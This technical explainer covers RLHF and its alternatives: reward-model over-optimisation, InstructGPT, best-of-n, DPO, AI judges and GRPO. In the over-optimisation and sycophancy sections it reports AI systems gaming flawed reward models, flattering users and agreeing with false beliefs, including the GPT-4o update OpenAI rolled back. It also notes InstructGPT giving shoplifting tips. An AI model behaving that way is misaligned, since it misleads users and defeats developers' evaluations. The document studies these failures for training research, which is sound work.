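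> Problem: So sorry to hear this. Request: Please accept our sincere apologies.

The reward model gives D a score of 6, but an accurate one would give it −2. The scores for A, B and C are correct. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

| | Probability of D | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| $\beta$ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
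| $\beta$ = 1 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.58 |
| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 5.79 | −1.83 |

Mild optimisation helps, because C becomes more common while D stays rare. As the penalty weakens further, D becomes the most common output. The fault does not show in the learned score, and a test on summaries from the reference model would probably miss it, because only one in a thousand of those summaries is D.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with real labellers. They trained several policies against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths. As the penalty weakened, human preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements. One heavily optimised policy summarised a post about taking up gymnastics with a sentence that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics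 hobby".

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

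$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls. Larger reward models had about the same $a$ but a smaller $b$, so their peak was higher and came later.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with different kinds of error. Random errors in the scores direct part of the optimisation towards outputs that were overrated by chance, which makes the gold score rise more slowly but shouldn't make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, but a reward model that has learned this will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

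A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The policy with 6 billion weights gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a rubric, or list of criteria. During training on medical questions, the score on a separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, quality fell by 22 points from its peak.

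### Sycophancy

Reinforcement learning can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong, if labellers' choices have taught the reward model to favour it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested this with the reward model Anthropic used for its assistant Claude 2. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring answers increased some forms of sycophancy. Both people and the reward model sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

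In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the formula for the best policy to work out when this happens. Suppose a company employee asks, "This customer isn't owed a refund, right?", when the rules say she is. The reference model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.5}$, or 2.72, and the policy agrees 54% of the time. If corrections scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would fall to 14%. The change is smaller when the reference model almost always corrects the employee. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a 0.5 advantage for agreement would raise that to about 3%.

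Real answers of each kind vary in score. Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimisation, the average score of each kind determines whether agreement becomes more or less common. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the averages.

Their analysis shows how RLHF can increase sycophancy, but not how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from RLHF. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8%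 during preference training, then to 93.5% during the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

These models learned directly from comparisons, so the results may not apply to training with a separate reward model and PPO. They are still a good reason not to blame labellers' preferences for all sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found that preferred answers in three preference datasets were only modestly more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreement was appropriate.

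The best-known case of an update making sycophancy worse involved GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

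The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't say how much each change contributed. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time, which may have little to do with whether the advice was good.

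OpenAI's checks had not stopped the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable test results and user feedback. User ratings were part of both the reward and the evidence for releasing the model, so a bias in them could affect both training and the release decision. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

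### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop training earlier. The company could save the policy at several points during training, have staff compare the summaries without seeing the scores, and keep the version they like best. A stronger KL penalty has a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the policy stop at a smaller KL divergence but did not change the gold score at a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

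More comparisons also help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' approach with a 70-billion-weight gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The greatest improvement they could get grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise that improvement by only 11%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the law still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

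Collecting fresh labels addresses the main cause of the decline, because the reward model is then trained on the policy's new outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances are additive, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a mistake made by only one has less effect. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

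To limit sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference model. In the refund example, this penalty is 0.5, which cancels the bias and brings agreement back to 30%. The method requires a reliable way to recognise such answers, and it leaves the original 30% in place. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the sycophancy may already exist before preference training. They recommend addressing it in the data for every stage, starting with pretraining.

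None of the remedies for over-optimisation would have stopped Ziegler and colleagues' model from copying. More data, fresh labels and multiple reward models all make the score better at predicting what labellers choose, but the labellers chose the copied summaries. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between people's labels and what people want. Ziegler's team closed much of the gap in its next project by working with the labellers. The company should read a sample of the preferred summaries before training on them, to check that they are what its support desk would want.

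## From single tasks to general instructions: the InstructGPT experiment

Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams used human feedback to train models for one task at a time, such as summarising Reddit posts. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the same three steps (demonstrations, a reward model, then reinforcement learning) to train models to handle the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. They also compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on the same prompts.

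### Where the prompts came from

The project needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent any to the original GPT-3 models, so labellers had to write the first ones. They wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. In early 2021 OpenAI released a first trial model, trained only on demonstrations. Customers sent it requests through the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. Most of the later prompts came from these requests.

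Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from the training prompts and kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. They split the prompts into training, validation and test sets by customer, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts the models had never trained on. About 46% of the prompts were requests for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 4% were requests for a summary. More than 96% were in English.

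About 40 contractors did the labelling. The three stages used these training prompts:

| Stage | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The prompts in the first row are less varied than their number suggests. When a labeller wrote an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers turned it into several training prompts, each with a different selection of those examples.

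### Four ways to use GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3, each at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights:

- Plain GPT-3 received the customer's prompt and nothing else.
- Prompted GPT-3 received a fixed few-shot passage first, to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each trying to write the best passage, and the reward model picked the winner.
- The SFT model trained on the demonstrations.
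- The PPO model trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a KL penalty. It wrote about 256,000 answers during training, or roughly eight per prompt.

All three sizes of InstructGPT used a single reward model with 6 billion weights. A larger one would have needed much more computing, and its training was less stable.

The researchers trained the SFT models for 16 epochs, although validation loss got worse after the first. They kept going because the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings continued to improve. They picked the final SFT models by reward score, which predicted labellers' preferences better than validation loss did.

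The InstructGPT paper doesn't explain why the measures disagreed, but validation loss also penalises good answers that are worded differently from the labeller's. The company should therefore save some checkpoints after validation loss starts to rise and compare their summaries too.

The PPO models started from a separate set of SFT models, which had trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Comparing the SFT and PPO models therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of adding the PPO stage.

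### What labellers preferred

Labellers liked plain GPT-3 least, then prompted GPT-3, then SFT, and they liked PPO best. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. (The name InstructGPT refers to PPO models with an extra ingredient, described below, that made little difference to labellers' preferences.)

These are the results for the largest InstructGPT model, against other models of the same size:

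| Alternative | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| Prompted GPT-3 | 71% |
| SFT model | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The few-shot passage made a large difference for two hours' work. InstructGPT's odds of beating plain GPT-3 were 5.7 to 1, but its odds of beating prompted GPT-3 were only 2.4 to 1. On the Bradley–Terry scale of log odds, the passage closed about half the gap. The passage also had to work for every kind of request. The company can write its prompt for a single task, so its gain from prompting might be larger than the gain measured here.

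InstructGPT's leads over prompted GPT-3 and the SFT model are too close to tell apart, given margins of error of 4 and 2 percentage points respectively. The SFT model ranked higher than prompted GPT-3 overall, but by these figures its advantage over a good prompt may have been small at the largest model size.

The models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two instruction collections from 2021, did worse than the SFT model even though each had trained on roughly a million examples. Ouyang and colleagues say this is because the collections didn't match what customers wanted. Public datasets tend to cover tasks that software can mark easily, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The company would likewise do better to train on its own customers' emails than on a much larger public collection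 of summaries.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, including summarising, require the model to use only information from the prompt. On these tasks, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The drop is large, but the company couldn't accept invented details in a fifth of its summaries. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from demonstrations and how much from reinforcement learning.

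The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions. By automatic scoring, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, the SFT model 27%, and InstructGPT 69%. Other researchers pointed out that this scoring overstated the gains, and human raters found only small improvements. In one version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the published conference version they say only "more often". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

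When a prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average automatic toxicity score of 0.40 compared with 0.29. So the training made the model better at following both kinds of instruction. The model also gave tips on shoplifting when asked, which the researchers attributed to training data that prioritized helpfulness.

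InstructGPT showed no clear improvement on bias. One test pairs a sentence such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" with the same sentence using "she". A model scores best if it assigns both the same probability. InstructGPT did about as well as GPT-3 by default, and worse when told to be respectful. However, the test penalises any strong preference between the two sentences, even one that goes against the stereotype, so a more confident model can look more biased.

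### New kinds of request

InstructGPT could sometimes follow kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues show it writing a French story about a time-travelling frog and answering questions about computer code. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. When they asked for the frog story in Swedish, InstructGPT answered mostly in English.

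The model still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories instead of rejecting the premise. It also did worse when an instruction asked for a summary with a set number of sentences or contained several explicit constraints, as the house format does with its two labels and word limit.

### PPO-ptx: keeping the benchmark scores

Training only on customers' requests made the PPO models worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, and worry that a high tax would discourage developers from using the method.

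To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning. This version is called PPO-ptx, and its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward after the KL penalty, as before. In the second, $z$ is a text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\pi(z)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to it. The constant $\gamma$, set to 27.8, is the weight on this term. At each step the software computes one gradient from the policy's answers and another from pretraining text, and adds them.

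These are scores for the 175-billion-weight models, with worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
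| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of what PPO had lost, and on HellaSwag it beat GPT-3. It did less well without worked examples, scoring only 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3 and 13.1 for PPO. The SFT model scored 15.8, so supervised fine-tuning had also hurt performance.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute for the pretraining term. In tests on the smallest model, the researchers raised $\beta$ to 2, which is 100 times its usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty only covers answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to stop the policy from changing on other kinds of text, such as the passages in a reading test. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of such text.

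The extra term doubled the training time, because the researchers used eight pretraining texts for every answer the policy wrote. They also warn that the term could bring back unwanted behaviour from the pretraining data.

### How fair was the comparison?

The RLHF models were trained using far more human work than the SFT models. In addition to the demonstrations, labellers ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts. The RLHF models were also trained on prompts much more like the test prompts, which came from customers. Only 11% of the demonstration prompts came from customers, compared with 80% of the ranking prompts and all of those used in reinforcement learning.

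The SFT models did get some help from the rankings, because the reward model's scores determined which checkpoint to keep, but this is a much smaller use of the rankings than training on them. A fairer test would have had labelers use their ranking time to write more demonstrations for customers' prompts, but the paper doesn't report one. The results are good evidence that the full pipeline beats its first stage alone, but they don't show that a ranking improves a model more than a demonstration that takes the same time to produce.

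Another concern is that most of the judges had also supplied the preferences used to train the models, so the models might have learned only the tastes of a few individuals. To check this, the researchers hired a separate group who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which is good evidence against this concern. But both groups came through the same hiring companies, and neither had written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

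The test prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little.

Fine-tuning took far less computing than pretraining. The largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to fine-tune (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second) and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. Those were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method, so the published figures don't describe them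 exactly.

### How the pipeline has changed

Later developers kept the same basic methods but changed how much they used each one and in what order. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, which starts with about a million example answers, most of them written by other models. The model then goes through preference training on about a million pairs of answers, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers software can check.

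DeepSeek R1 gave reinforcement learning a much larger role. Its developers first fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until scores stopped improving much. They used the best outputs of that model to build a set of about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT. They added reward models for general preferences only at the end, alongside more automatic checks.

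By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then combining them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. For each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, the developers train a specialist from the base model, using SFT and then reinforcement learning with rewards suited to that field. They use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and so doesn't need PPO's value network.

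A single model then learns from all the specialists through on-policy distillation. This model, called the student, writes its own answers, and training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

where the teacher is one of the specialists. It is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty, with a specialist in place of the reference model. Suppose the student writes "Request: Replacement" for Dana's email, giving "Replacement" a probability of 0.30, and a teacher gives it only 0.01. The logarithm of the ratio is 3.4, so training pushes that token down strongly. If the two models agree on the rest of the summary, the rest hardly changes. A reward model, by contrast, would give the whole summary one low score without showing which word was wrong.

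Lambert reports that DeepSeek-V4 combined more than ten specialists and that Kimi K3, another recent model, combined nine. Not all developers use this method, and those who do arrange it in different ways. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

The model the company would prompt today has usually been through a pipeline like this already, whereas the prompted model in the InstructGPT experiment was a base model. The company therefore can't use the 71% figure to estimate how much it would gain by adding its own feedback training.

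## Alternatives to the full loop: rated samples, direct preference training and automatic graders

The loop behind InstructGPT needs tens of thousands of human rankings, a reward model, and reinforcement learning software that runs four networks at once. Some later methods drop the reinforcement learning, some also drop the separate reward model, and some replace the labellers with software.

### FeedME: training on top-rated samples

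The updated InstructGPT models that OpenAI gave its customers weren't trained with PPO. OpenAI published no details at first, but later described their training in an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this method FeedME, which *SuperHF* (2023) expands as "feedback made easy". OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, using PPO with a reward model.

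Suppose the company's model writes summaries A, B and C of Dana's email with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as before, and does about as well on other emails. It writes ten summaries for each of 200 emails, and staff rate all 2,000 from 1 to 7. About 200 summaries get the top rating. The company then fine-tunes the model on those summaries, with the same loss it would use for demonstrations. This method needs neither a reward model nor human-written summaries.

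The drawback is that the other 1,800 ratings have no effect on the model, so a summary rated 6 counts for as much as one rated 1. Training makes C more likely, and A and B become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Nothing in the data shows that leaving out the request is a fault.

OpenAI did not disclose the method, which misled outsiders for a while. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author had spent months attributing mode collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. Mode collapse is when a model keeps returning to the same few outputs. Dozens of people heard this explanation and none objected, but the model had never been trained with RLHF.

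RLHF could still have been an indirect cause. When asked which models had produced the top-rated samples, OpenAI's Jan Leike answered, "A mix of previously trained models." If some of those had been through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on their samples would have copied their habits. His answer also means the samples weren't strictly on-policy, since many came from models other than the one being trained.

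There is little public evidence on how well FeedME worked compared with PPO. *SuperHF* fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on the preferred answers from 49,516 comparisons, and borrowed the name FeedME for the result. Adding RLHF afterwards raised the reward only slightly. Perhaps the preferred answers had already taught the model most of what the reward model looked for, or the reinforcement learning didn't work very well. The better of two answers can also be mediocre, so selecting preferred answers is a weaker filter than requiring a rating of 7 out of 7.

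### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can do the filtering instead of labellers. In best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score.

A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, so the best of four summaries is C unless all four are A or B. The software therefore returns C with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. It returns A only if all four are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13.

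| | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Best of 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

Without any training, best of four reaches an average score of 1.21, close to the maximum of about 1.26 for any policy with a KL divergence of 0.52 from the reference model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which best-of-n had a better trade-off between quality and divergence than reinforcement learning did.

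They also corrected a formula that many earlier papers had used for the divergence:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16, but the true values in the table are lower. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable, as with long texts, and n isn't too large. Papers that used it outside these conditions will have made best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

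The same paper shows that the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. If one of n + 1 samples is set aside at random, it is the best of them with probability 1/(n + 1), assuming no ties, and then no selection from the other n can beat it. Best of four therefore wins at most 80% of the time and best of 16 at most about 94%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few samples.

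Best-of-n can over-optimise too. Summary D, the empty apology that a faulty reward model scored at 6, had a probability of 0.001. Best of 16 would return it 1.6% of the time, and best of 1,000 63% of the time.

This approach also takes more computing, because the company would have to generate 16 summaries for every email for as long as it used the system. It can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the winning summaries, a method Meta used for Llama 2. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and says it is among the most widely used methods and the least documented. Successful projects have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.

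There are two common ways to choose the winners, which Lambert illustrates with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt keeps one answer per prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is only 0.6. The company should be wary of the second method. The pairwise loss never compares summaries of different emails, so if one email's summary scores 0.9 and another's scores 0.6, that doesn't mean the first summary is better.

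As a control, Lambert also suggests fine-tuning a second model on the same number of randomly chosen samples. If the model trained on the highest-scoring samples does no better, the reward model isn't helping.

### DPO: learning from comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both the preferred and the rejected answer from each comparison, and it needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best possible policy. That formula gives the policy's probabilities when the scores are known. Taking logarithms and solving for the score turns it around. For a single email, so that the notation can omit $x$, the result is

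$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

This looks useless at first, because nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model. But the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z$ is the same for both. It cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$r_C - r_B = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

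The last step is to put this difference into the loss for training a reward model, with the policy $\pi$ that is now in training in place of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{preferred}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

The loss contains only probabilities that the language model can compute, so ordinary gradient steps can reduce it. In effect, the language model is its own reward model, and an answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when training began.

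The running example confirms the algebra. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy writes C with probability 0.343 and B with probability 0.379, and the reference probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. The logarithm of 0.343/0.1 is 1.23, and the logarithm of 0.379/0.3 is 0.23. Their difference is 1, which matches the gap between the reward model's scores of 2 for C and 1 for B. The loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. When C won the comparison, each gradient step raises the probability of C's tokens and lowers the probability of B's. As with a reward model, the push weakens as the implied scores better predict the choice. Its weight falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.27 at a difference of 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

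If 27% of labellers choose B, training settles at a difference of 1, as it did for the reward model. But if every recorded choice favours C, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the policy can move much further from the reference model than the company intended. This is a real danger when each comparison has only one label. Lambert describes variants that address it, including conservative DPO, which assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong.

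DPO also needs less memory than PPO. The software can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory. Only one network then has to stay in memory, compared with four for PPO.

### How DPO compares with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had released, starting from a 6-billion-weight model already fine-tuned on summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling setting. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

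Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone produced a model barely better than the starting one. The rejected summaries seem to matter, at least when the filter is so weak that a summary has to win only one comparison to pass.

The PPO baselines may not have been very strong. For a test on conversations, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO-trained model but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a small base model. They used best of 128 as a stand-in for PPO instead, and DPO did about as well or better. However, they had barely tuned DPO.

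Later comparisons have mostly favoured reinforcement learning. Lambert reviews several, some of which used the same training data with different algorithms, and concludes that DPO and similar methods are "a hair behind". He still recommends that most people start with DPO, because it is simple and the data usually matters much more than the algorithm.

One likely reason for the gap is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. As the model changes during training, it starts making mistakes that aren't in the comparisons, so the loss doesn't measure them. Online versions of DPO sample new answers from the current model and collect new preferences for them, which brings back some of the work DPO was meant to save.

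The other suspected reason is that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' implied scores, so it can fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger proportion. Suppose training on comparisons between B and C lowers the preferred summary, C, from 0.10 to 0.08 and B from 0.30 to 0.05. With $\beta$ at 1, the difference in implied scores is 1.57 and the loss is 0.19, lower than the ideal policy's 0.31. But A, which leaves out what the customer wants, has risen from 0.60 to 0.87. Lambert says researchers don't yet know how much harm this does in practice. The company could guard against it by including comparisons with A and tracking the probability of the preferred summaries as well as the loss.

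The best source of comparisons is also unsettled. Tülu 3 found that some of the answers should come from the model in training. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 did well with a cruder method, in which a 32-billion-weight Qwen model wrote all the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-weight one wrote all the rejected answers. This suggests that a clear difference in quality between the answers can matter more than which model wrote them. For a house format, though, the answers have to differ in how well they follow the format, and a large model and a small model might both ignore the 25-word limit.

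### AI judges and written rubrics

No human labeller made the Olmo 3 comparisons, and Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO now contain preferences from AI models. Instead of making thousands of individual choices, people write a page of instructions describing what they want, and a model applies them to each pair of answers. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a model follow written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers.

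The instructions have a large effect on the judgements. Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-4 two different prompts for comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's. One asked which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked which was more concise. These were the results, with the human judgements for comparison:

| Judge | Preferred DPO to PPO | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
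| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions conciseness | 54% | 67% |
| People | 58% | 65% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 ranked PPO ahead because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Yet it agreed with individual people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so a high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that a judge is safe to train on. People's random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias towards length remains, and training will amplify it. Lambert adds that models used as judges tend to favour outputs like their own.

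A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For the company, these might be whether the summary names the fault, includes every request, and contains only statements the email supports. The answers depend less on taste than the answer to "Which is better?", but a policy can still over-optimise against them, as *Rubric Dropout* found.

### Checkable rewards and GRPO

For some tasks, software can check whether an answer is right. It can compare the final line of a mathematical solution with the known answer, or run a program against a set of tests. Lambert calls training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check works the same way however much training has changed the policy, so the answers needn't resemble anything a labeller has seen. It can still be incomplete, like the format check that doesn't test whether the request is right.

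Developers often combine these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO estimates the expected reward by averaging the scores of several answers to the same prompt, instead of using a value network as PPO does.

Suppose the company's grader gives half a point for the correct format (both labels and at most 25 words) and up to half a point for coverage. Summary A has the wrong format and half the content, so it scores 0.25. B scores 0.50 and C scores 1. The policy writes four summaries of Dana's email, which happen to be A, A, B and C. Their average score is 0.50. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and then usually divides by the standard deviation, here 0.31:

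| Summary | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| A | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.63 |

Every token in a summary gets that summary's advantage, and the update proceeds as in PPO. Training makes C more likely and A less likely. It neither reinforces nor discourages B, which is exactly average for this group. In a group of three As and one B, B would have been the best, so training would have reinforced it. Later, when the policy writes C most of the time, B will be below average and training will discourage it.

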